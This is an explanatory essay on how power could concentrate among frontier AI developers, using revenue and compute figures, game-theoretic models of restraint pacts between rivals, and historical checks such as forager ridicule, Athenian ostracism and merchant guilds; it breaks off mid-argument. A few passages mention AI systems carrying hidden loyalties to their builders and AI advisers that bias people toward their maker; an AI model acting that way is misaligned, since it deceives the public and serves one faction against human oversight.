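# Norms and reciprocal obligations as checks on concentrated power among AI developers

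## What concentrated power among AI developers would mean

Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can impose its will on others who have no effective way to resist or remove it. This matters for artificial intelligence because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and those models may come to do much of the work that now takes very large numbers of people. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

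No AI developer rules anybody today. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing which problems to work on, Hadshar (2025), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, says that power is still fairly spread out. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. She worries that AI could change this.

### Three meanings of power

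Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. When people discuss the power of AI companies, they can mean at least three things. Market share is a company's portion of sales, or of the supply of something everyone needs, such as chips. A lead in capability means having models that can do what rivals' models cannot. Political or military power is the ability to use law, money or force to make rules for other people or to ignore the rules they make.

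An actor often has one of these without the others. A company can outsell its rivals while one of them keeps a better model in-house, since developers already use some models they have not released. A government can command an army without owning any AI models. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI cannot tell whether Google's own AI laboratory had more computing power available than OpenAI did at the end of 2025.

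Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI helps an actor gain power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A large market share does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

### How concentrated the industry is now

Revenue figures allow a rough comparison of only Anthropic and OpenAI, because the other three developers are part of larger companies. Anthropic had to publish its results before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports them from the company's filing. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and its figure comes from one unnamed person, as reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and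 Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

For computing power, Epoch AI estimates separately who owns the chips and who uses them, and it calls the figures for use tentative.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | July to September 2026 | Nolan; company filing, treated here as unaudited |
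| OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion | July to September 2026 | The Straits Times; one unnamed person, unaudited |
| Combined run rate of the two | $105 billion, up from $30 billion in January | August 2026 | You and Bye; partly from press reports, unaudited |
| World AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | October to December 2025 | Epoch AI; estimate |
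| World AI computing power used by the five frontier developers | Under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; tentative estimate |
| World AI computing power used by OpenAI alone | 10–15% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; tentative estimate |

The revenue gap is probably narrower than it looks. Anthropic books the full value of certain sales made through cloud companies and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 2026).

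Ownership of AI computing hardware is more concentrated than its use, and the owners are mostly not the best-known model developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for computing power, and one of those companies, Google, competes with both. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI. A developer can therefore lead in sales and still need its rivals' hardware. Chip supply is more concentrated still. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

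All this is far from ruling the world. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to an unaudited figure from the company's filing, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is less than a tenth of one per cent of annual world output, which is over $100 trillion.

### From market share to political power

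The argument that such companies could still come to dominate everyone else begins with labour. Large projects need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi, in an interview recorded in December 2025, that needing this cooperation limits how crazy a project can be, whether it is a company or a coup. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that limit, because an owner with enough money and chips could run more copies, which would not refuse to work.

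The bargain between governments and citizens would weaken for the same reason. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capital, skilled people and labour have historically depended on one another, and that once machines end this dependence, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. A state that draws most of its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to care whether its people are healthy and productive, much as some oil-rich autocracies can neglect theirs.

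There are early signs of small workforces earning enormous sums. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company also said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code that month. But its headcount grew by about 170% over the year, which suggests that people had not become dispensable. Nobody knows when they might. In the survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the gap of almost seventy years between the answers is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

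AI research is also labour, and automating it could widen a lead in capability. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, better systems would build still better ones, a feedback loop that people in the field call an intelligence explosion. As an illustration, if some measure of capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two months, a rival still six months behind has only one-eighth. Rivals may start their own acceleration soon afterwards, so the outcome depends heavily on how long the head start is, how fast capability grows, and how often the lead changes hands.

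Money can also compound a lead. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments fund more computing power. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration and doubts that the pace could last unless AI greatly sped up the whole economy. If either loop continued long enough, it would produce a decisive lead, an advantage so large that other developers could no longer punish the leader or catch up.

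Even a decisive lead is not yet rule over others. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to cross that gap:

- An actor could seize an institution, for instance with military AI systems that obey one official instead of the law, or that carry a hidden loyalty to whoever built them.
- An actor could become so rich that governments depend on it, or can no longer make it comply.
- An actor could interfere with people's understanding of events, through AI advisers that favour their maker or lobbying tailored to each legislator, so that opposition never forms.

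The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these matters most, and they could feed one another.

Power could become concentrated without a coup. In the future that Hadshar sketched for Qureshi, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates compete over handouts to voters who have no jobs, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Carvalho adds that once whole industries rely on a company's AI, the company can hurt a country or a firm by cutting off access, which gives it a means of coercion.

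Any of these steps could fail. The research loop might stall and let other developers catch up. Commercial competition might keep strong models widely available, and people who hold power now have strong reasons to defend it if they can see what is happening. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, and in it market power grows into political power only if the leading companies are hard to catch. His argument about lost mutual dependence has no such condition. Several evenly matched companies could together leave most people with nothing to bargain with, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on AI developers to restrain one another.

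### Who could end up dominant

The dominant actor could be a company, a small group inside it, or a government that controls it. A company might become dominant through wealth and a lasting lead over its competitors. A small group inside the company could take control if AI systems replaced the employees and managers who might otherwise object. A government could take over the company or direct it in the name of national security. Carvalho notes that states took control of factories during major wars, and he thinks AI's military uses make similar takeovers more likely, even in peacetime.

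Stopping one of these actors may help another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The actors can also be hard to separate. In a fictional scenario from the same guide, the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, and within a few years its executives are quietly steering the government that was supposed to oversee them.

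### Norms, reciprocal obligations and institutional constraints

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than through a court. For example, nobody arrests a man who pushes into a bakery queue, but the other customers glare at him and he usually goes to the back. A reciprocal obligation is a duty that each party keeps on condition that the others keep theirs. For example, two families may take turns driving each other's children to school, and if one stops, so does the other. An institutional constraint is a rule backed by a body with authority to enforce it, such as a board, a court or a regulator. A restaurant, for instance, keeps its kitchen clean partly because an inspector can close it.

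Each of these works because the restrained party needs something, whether the good opinion of the other customers, the lifts to school or permission to stay open. A developer with a decisive lead might need nothing from anyone, so all three are more likely to work before such a lead exists.

### When safety and the spread of power pull apart

Restraint can serve two purposes. One is to make AI safe by preventing accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. The other is to keep power spread out enough that nobody can dominate the rest.

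Suppose a developer finds that its newest model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and offers the model only to twelve vetted organisations. This lowers the risk of misuse, but the model is also better at research, software and strategic advice than anything the public can get. The twelve organisations therefore gain an advantage over everyone else, and the developer chooses who receives it. Other safety measures also guard against concentrated power. For example, an audit for hidden objectives could catch a loyalty that an executive planted in a model as well as a goal that the model picked up by accident.

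There is a serious case for having only a few careful developers. 80,000 Hours, which does not endorse it overall, gives the main arguments: a sole developer would have no competitors and so no commercial reason to skimp on safety, and fewer holders of dangerous capabilities would mean fewer chances of catastrophic misuse. The misuse argument gets stronger with each developer that drops out. The competition argument is weaker because it applies fully only to a monopoly, since two careful companies can race each other as hard as five.

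*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, takes the opposite view that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a "safety conscious" laboratory or a well-behaved AI. It argues that the loss of liberty in the McCarthy years and in Edward Snowden's time was not worth it in hindsight, even though there were real Soviet spies and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists. It also credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. The essay grants that AI's risks are real, but it does not estimate how much harm wide access to dangerous models might do, which is the other side's main question.

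Much of the disagreement is about what would keep a careful developer careful once nobody could replace it. A contest to become the sole developer could also make everyone in it more reckless. Hadshar is sceptical of a single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and worries about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about a design, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, in which a governing body would contract with several competing developers.

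## Why rivals keep a promise of restraint, and when they break it

Two AI developers can both want a slower race and still end up in a fast one. Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by breaking a promise, or defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept the promise than if both broke it. Two self-interested players will both defect if they play only once. In a repeated game, where the same players keep meeting, each has a reason to keep the promise because the other can reward or punish its behavior in later rounds.

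### What cheating costs

Suppose two developers promise each other to hold back, for instance by testing every new model for three months before using it to build the next one. In each period, each developer either holds back or races. These are a developer's payoffs for one period, with the letters that game theorists normally use:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
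| **It races** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, as are all the others in this example. Nobody has measured them for real companies.

If the game is played once, a developer that races gets 5 instead of 3 when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Now the game goes on indefinitely. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values the next period compared with the present one. It is low if the developer is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. Each developer announces that it will hold back as long as the other does, and will race forever after a breach.

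A developer that keeps the promise gets R in every period, which is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, or R/(1 − d) in total. A developer that breaks it gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A developer with d = 0.9 is well above it, since keeping the promise is worth 30 to the developer and breaking it is worth only 14.

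Permanent racing is more punishment than the deterrent needs. The cheater gains 2 today and loses 2 in each later period of racing. At d = 0.9, one period of punishment costs it 1.8, which is too little, but two periods cost it 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. A short punishment is also easier to believe in, because racing hurts the punisher too, and it lets the parties recover from a misunderstanding. (It still has an ugly feature in this setting: people outside the two companies, who promised nothing, also bear the risks of the race.)

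The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if there is a later period in which to retaliate. If both developers know which period will be the last, nothing deters them from cheating in it. Since both will cheat then anyway, nothing deters cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. A developer convinced that one particular model will settle the contest is in roughly this position.

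### When a breach stays hidden

So far the cheater has enjoyed only one period before its rival responds. Suppose instead that the breach goes unseen for L periods. The cheater then collects T for L periods and P afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × P/(1 − d).

Comparing this with R/(1 − d) and rearranging as before gives d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is again 0.5 here. A delay therefore has the same effect as impatience. At d = 0.9, where keeping the promise is worth 30:

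| Periods before discovery (L) | d^L | Value of cheating | Does restraint survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | No |

More patience can make up for slow detection. At d = 0.99, the promise would hold even if a breach stayed hidden for 68 periods. Inspection could also help by shortening the detection delay, L.

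### When cheating might win everything

Patience is much less help if cheating might produce a decisive lead, because the threat of punishment assumes that somebody will still be able to punish. Suppose one period of cheating wins everything with probability q. Winning is worth W = 20 per period for ever, much more than the two developers could share by holding back, because the winner can also take from everybody else. If the attempt fails, both race from then on and the cheater gets P. Cheating is now worth

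T + d[qW + (1 − q)P]/(1 − d).

Setting this against R/(1 − d) and solving for q, restraint survives only if

q ≤ [R − (1 − d)T − dP] / [d(W − P)].

At d = 0.9, the top of the fraction is 3 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 and the bottom is 0.9 × 19 = 17.1, so restraint fails once q exceeds about 9.4%. Increasing d raises this limit only slightly. As d approaches 1, the single period's gain from cheating stops mattering and the limit approaches (R − P)/(W − P), which is 2/19, or about 10.5%. If q is higher than that, restraint fails however patient the rivals are.

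The percentage depends heavily on the size of the prize. For very patient developers, the limit would be about 22% if W were 10 and about 4% if W were 50. The example also allows the cheater only one attempt. If both developers could keep trying for the lead once they were racing, cheating would look even better, since with these numbers an even chance of 20 is worth far more than a certain 1.

Hidden breaches and decisive leads each make the other a greater threat to the promise. Suppose each hidden period of cheating carries a 3% chance of winning everything, well under the limit for a single period. At d = 0.9, the promise holds with two hidden periods but fails with three. Without the chance of a decisive lead, it would hold with six.

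Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the extreme case of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeating the encounter does not help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. AI developers are probably in a better position. One hidden training run is unlikely to guarantee a rival's elimination, and where the chance of elimination is small, the threat of later retaliation still works as a deterrent.

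Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, even if no single model were suddenly far better than the rest.

### Promises by a party that expects to grow stronger

A promise can also fail when nobody cheats in secret and all sides understand each other perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses two states that divide some benefit between them in every period. Either can go to war to secure a share permanently, but war destroys part of the benefit, so both would gain from a peaceful deal. That deal can break down when one state is about to become stronger.

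Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance from the next period onwards, and that war destroys 10% of the benefit. The declining state can fight now and expect 70% of the remaining 90%, or 63% of the original benefit in every period. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 54%, which is what it could then expect from a war, leaving the declining state with 46%.

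The rising state would like to avoid this war, so it promises, perhaps sincerely, to leave the declining state 63% for ever. But once the rising state is strong, keeping the promise would leave it with 37% when it could fight for 54%, and the declining state can foresee this. Even getting the entire benefit in the first period would not compensate the declining state if its discount factor were above about 0.69. So it fights while it still has the better odds.

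Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from a deal. The surplus is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If war destroys 10% and both states are very patient, bargaining breaks down when the chance of winning shifts by a little over 11 percentage points.

A developer that expects automated research to carry it far ahead is in a position like that of the rising state. It might promise today not to exploit that lead, but its rivals would have good reason to ask what will hold it to the promise once they can no longer hurt it. They could abandon a pact and race while they still have a chance, much as a declining state might fight early.

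The analogy is loose. A company cannot seize a permanent share of the AI industry by force, and a rival without a good alternative might have to accept the deal and hope the leader keeps its word. That would avoid a race now but would not stop the leader from dominating later. A promise by the future winner does little to prevent concentrated power unless something other than the weaker parties' threats will still bind the winner.

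### How people behave in repeated games

The formulas show when restraint can be worthwhile, but not whether people will choose it. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (final version 2018), pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 people, 32 combinations of payoffs and game length, and 157,170 choices. The two economists had co-authored 40% of the papers, but their main results also held in other researchers' data.

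Since no laboratory game can last forever, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play another. The chance of another round stands in for d. When a game ended, the players moved on to a new one, and the survey mostly compares their first-round choices.

By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the opening round when the chance of another round, d, was high enough to meet the condition d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), compared with 14% when it was too low (a group that includes single-round games). The condition matters a great deal, but about half the players defected from the start even when it was met.

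One reason is that a player cannot be sure what the other will do. Under a stricter test, cooperating must be the better choice even for a player who thinks the other is only 50% likely to cooperate. This raises the minimum d in the two-developer example from 0.5 to 0.6, because the test also includes the loss from being the only one to hold back. In the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated at the start when the payoffs passed this test, compared with 16% when they did not.

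In their own 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette set the chance of another round at 0.75. With one set of payoffs, this passed the ordinary threshold of 0.72 but not the stricter one of 0.82, and an estimated 66% of players followed a strategy of always defecting. With the same chance of another round but a much smaller temptation to cheat, the estimate was zero. A promise between developers would probably not last if keeping it were, in theory, only slightly better for them than breaking it.

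People also needed practice before the chance of future rounds had a large effect on whether they cooperated. For one set of payoffs, the pooled data imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game people play, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. This is not encouraging for AI developers, who won't have a series of practice races to learn from.

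Kindness seems to matter little. When one team of experimenters asked players why they cooperated, most said they wanted the most points in the long run. People's generosity in a separate money-sharing task did not predict whether they cooperated in games where cooperation could benefit them. Three simple strategies accounted for most behaviour: always defecting, cooperating until the other player first defects and never again, and tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move.

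Players could cooperate despite some uncertainty about what the other had done. In one set of experiments, chance reversed each player's choice one time in eight, and cooperation was still about as common as the survey suggests it would be with perfect information. In another, cooperation fell as the signals became noisier. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists perfectly observable actions among the requirements for sustaining cooperation by threats, and concludes that AI development cannot meet those requirements. The laboratory results suggest that requiring perfect observability is too strict. But those experiments only made information unreliable, whereas a secret training run might stay hidden for a long time, and no player in the pooled games could knock the other out. The games are decent evidence about how temptation and patience affect cooperation,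 but they did not test what happens when one side can gain a decisive lead.

### How much trust a promise needs

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, use a similar game to ask what would make AI companies more willing to develop their systems responsibly. They identify five factors, which correspond to the symbols used above, with p for the probability that the other developer will cooperate:

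| Factor | A developer is more likely to cooperate if it… | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | expects the other to cooperate | higher p |
| Shared upside | gains a lot when both cooperate | higher R |
| Low exposure | loses little when it alone cooperates | higher S |
| Low advantage | gains little by cheating a cooperator | lower T |
| Shared downside | suffers badly when both race | lower P |

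A developer cooperates if pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. With the payoffs for a single period, this condition never holds. Repetition changes the payoffs because each choice also affects later periods. At d = 0.9, with permanent racing after a breach, mutual restraint is worth 30, cheating a cooperator 14, mutual racing from the start 10, and being cheated 9. Holding back is then the better choice if the other developer is more than about 6% likely to do the same.

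This margin shrinks quickly if cheating could produce a decisive lead. Suppose the loser gets nothing once its rival has won. If a period of cheating has a 5% chance of winning everything, the trust required rises to about 16%. The limit worked out earlier, for developers who trust each other completely, was a 9.4% chance. At 9%, just under that limit, each developer must be about 75% sure of the other.

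Trust is hard to create by talking. Fearon shows that when a state can announce its intentions without giving anything up, its rival learns nothing, since the state would announce whatever served it best. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted some bluster from St Petersburg, and the warnings changed few minds in Berlin. A developer that intends to keep a promise and one that intends to break it can publish the same statement. The promise is informative only if it involves something that a cheater would be unwilling to do.

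Askell and colleagues also consider how outsiders could change the incentives. Customers who pay less for unsafe products, courts that award damages and regulators that impose fines all reduce the advantage of cheating. A close contest increases it, because a small cut in safety work may then decide who comes first. They acknowledge that their game is oversimplified. Companies can hold back to different degrees, may cut safety without realising it, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. Such disagreement seems especially serious for a promise such as "adequate testing", since a punishment that one side considers justified will look like the first breach to the other.

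### A race with no promises

An older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), suggests what the developers would be trying to avoid. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI, and no team can punish another afterwards. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

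A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The three authors derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

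| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures are no forecast, since the model simply assumes that a team can buy speed with safety at a fixed rate. What is useful is the direction in which they move. Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. (There is an exception: if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win.)

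The teams in this model learn about their rivals' capabilities, and a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Reciprocity depends on developers being able to see how their rivals behave, since a team that sees its rival keeping a promise has a reason not to cut corners. In practice, it may be difficult to reveal developers' conduct without also revealing their capabilities.

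Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. That makes sense in their model, where the only danger is an AI disaster. But merging would also leave fewer organisations able to resist the one that wins. Promises between separate developers are attractive because they might slow the race without mergers, if enough of the conditions for reciprocity hold.

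### What reciprocity needs

With more than two developers there are more parties to watch, and racing to punish one of them also hurts those that kept their word. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, stresses that cooperation in large groups depends on who deals with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are possible. For AI developers, whose industry may or may not meet them, the conditions are roughly these:

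- The developers expect to go on dealing with one another, with no known last round.
- They care enough about the future to give up the immediate gain from cheating.
- They agree on what counts as a breach, and can discover one before it has paid off.
- Those who keep the promise can still punish a cheater, and are willing to.
- A single breach has only a small chance of producing a decisive lead.
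- Nobody expects power to shift so far that the strongest party will outgrow its promise.
- Each developer has good enough reason to believe that the others will hold back too.

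## How communities and traders held would-be rulers in check

Rivals of similar strength can keep each other to a promise because each can hurt the other. Someone much stronger is harder to restrain because no single victim can hurt him enough to deter him. Several people have to act together, often on behalf of someone they have no particular reason to help. Mobile foragers, Athenian citizens, medieval merchants and English barons all tried this, with mixed success.

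### Ridicule, desertion and killing among foragers

Levelling is joint action by members of a group to stop someone who tries to dominate it. Anthropologists had long noticed that nomadic hunter-gatherers have weak leaders and little ranking among adult men, and many attributed this to the fact that people who carry everything they own cannot accumulate wealth. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found this explanation incomplete, because herders and settled gardeners live quite differently but can be just as egalitarian. These societies seem to share small local groups and a strong dislike of bossiness, and his cross-cultural survey collected the ways in which they act on that dislike. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers dominate their leaders.

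The sanctions run from mild to lethal. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination.

Ridicule can look like plain rudeness to an outsider. Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, describes his last Christmas among the !Kung of southern Africa, who now ask to be called Ju/'hoansi. He bought them an ox of about 1,200 pounds, enough to give at least four pounds of meat to each of the 150 people he expected. For days, visitors told him it was a bag of bones, and one warned that people would fight over so little meat. When the butchers cut into the breast, they found about two inches of fat, and everybody except Lee burst out laughing.

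Hunters get the same treatment. A man who has killed something big should come home quietly and claim to have seen almost nothing, and the people who help him carry the meat complain about being dragged out for a pile of bones. Tomazo, himself a fine hunter, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and that some day his pride will make him kill somebody. By insulting the meat, Tomazo said, "we cool his heart and make him gentle." The group punishes boasting, which is much easier to spot than a plan to rule, and does so long before the hunter has any power to defend.

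Lee came to think he was a fair target. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut people off for not cooperating. One ox did not make up for that, and a large gift can itself be a claim to rank. The joke hurt his pride, but he still controlled all the tobacco. Ridicule probably works better on someone who will depend on the people mocking him.

Some communities killed men whom ridicule did not restrain. The cases that Boehm collected include !Kung communities that executed extremely aggressive men, and a Yaruro "chief" in South America whose people killed him for making his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person could carry out such a killing alone and by stealth, at little risk. Boehm excluded killings of supposed sorcerers in New Guinea because the anthropologist who reported them did not think that people were consciously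 singling out the aggressive.

A community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police, but bringing him down becomes much more dangerous once he has followers who will fight for him. Blood feuds are another obstacle, since the dead man's clan may take revenge, although his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

### How equal were foragers?

Boehm later built a theory of human history on this. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, and that the weak had to keep on dominating the strong to stay that way. (The equality was mostly among men.)

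Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, think this picture rests on a few unrepresentative recent peoples. They list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions and record inequality in 17 of them. The Calusa of southern Florida lived mainly on seafood and planted very little, yet they had a hereditary ruler, full-time soldiers and a single government that ruled 50 to 60 villages and collected tribute. Such places could have held many people even if they were rare. If one territory in 500 were as densely populated as the densest forager settlements of New Guinea, and the rest as sparsely populated as !Kung country, that one territory would hold about a quarter of the population.

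The !Kung may be a poor guide to the distant past. Their leaders lost authority after the 1920s, when Tswana headmen, backed by the state, took control of their territory. Two older accounts suggest that leadership had been hereditary. An outside power may therefore have partly produced the equality that is credited to the custom of insulting a hunter's meat.

All this seriously weakens Boehm's account of prehistory but does less damage to his account of how levelling works. Singh and Glowacki accept that some ancient societies resembled the mobile, fairly equal ones of recent times, and that people in egalitarian societies still try to dominate others, which is why those societies need strict rules against bullying. One hypothesis they review suggests that these rules fail where someone controls a rich, defensible patch of coast or river. Whoever controls it can exploit the others up to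 the point where they would do better to leave or fight. If the next patch is just as good, they will tolerate little exploitation.

### Exile by vote in Athens

Ostracism let the Athenians remove a powerful man without killing him. Ancient writers credit the reformer Cleisthenes with inventing it at the end of the sixth century BC, and its first recorded use was in about 487 BC.

Each winter the Athenian assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism that year, without naming anybody. If it voted yes, the citizens gathered in the marketplace about two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with one man's name scratched on it. There was no charge, trial or defence speech. According to the biographer Plutarch, the result counted only if at least 6,000 people voted, though according to another ancient account, 6,000 votes were needed against a single man.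 The man with the most votes had ten days to leave Athens and had to stay away for ten years, but he kept his property and citizenship.

The quorum stopped a small clique from exiling an enemy when turnout was low. But exile did not require a majority, at least in Plutarch's version. If 6,000 votes split almost evenly among three men, little more than 2,000 could exile one of them.

Athenian law did not define what a man had to do to be ostracised. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, attributes ostracism to suspicion of powerful men, because Peisistratus had been a popular leader and general before he became tyrant. Without a defined offence, citizens could act before anyone had attempted a coup, when there was nothing yet to prove in court. They could also exile a man simply because he annoyed them. In a story told by Plutarch, which may not be true, an illiterate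 voter asked the politician Aristides to write "Aristides" on his potsherd because he was sick of hearing him called "the Just".

Voters did not always choose independently either. Archaeologists found about 190 sherds in a well near the Acropolis, all with the name of Themistocles, who had built up Athenian sea power. The handwriting came from only a few people, who had evidently prepared the sherds to hand out.

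Ostracism was a mild punishment by the standards of the time. According to the historian Herodotus, a Spartan king expelled 700 Athenian households in 508 BC at the request of one faction. Ostracism removed only one man and left his family and fortune alone, so he and his friends had less reason to resist by force. The Athenians could also reverse it. When the Persians invaded in 480 BC, they recalled their exiles, and Aristides returned to command troops.

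Athens held its last ostracism in about 416 BC. Nicias and Alcibiades, two leading politicians who each had reason to fear the vote, reportedly combined their supporters against a lesser figure, Hyperbolus, who went into exile instead. The assembly was apparently still asked each year in the 320s whether to hold an ostracism. Plutarch says that people stopped using the procedure because they were disgusted to see it wasted on a man like Hyperbolus. Historians also point out that politicians had begun to prosecute their opponents for proposing illegal decrees, which, unlike ostracism, required an accusation.

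Athens had no tyrant during the seventy or so years in which it used ostracism. But it also chose many officials by lot and replaced them every year, so nobody can say how much ostracism helped prevent tyranny.

### Why merchants needed a guild

Foreign merchants in a medieval port could not vote a ruler into exile, but they could take their business elsewhere. This threat was weak if they made it one at a time. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated game to explain why, and how a guild could strengthen the threat.

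A ruler who wanted merchants to come promised to protect them, but once their goods were on the quay, he could seize them or let the locals do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 merchants visit every year. Each adds less to the ruler's annual income than the one before, because the best business comes first and each extra visitor costs something to house and guard. The first adds 99.5, the second 98.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the hundredth, for a total of 5,000. If any one of them leaves, the rest take over his best business, and the ruler loses only 0.5.

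Each merchant carries goods worth 20. A ruler who robs one merchant, and loses only that man's future visits, gains 20 now and loses 0.5 a year. If his discount factor is 0.9, the lost income is worth 4.5 today, so robbery pays. If all 100 merchants stay away, the loss is worth 450, far more than the 20 he gains.

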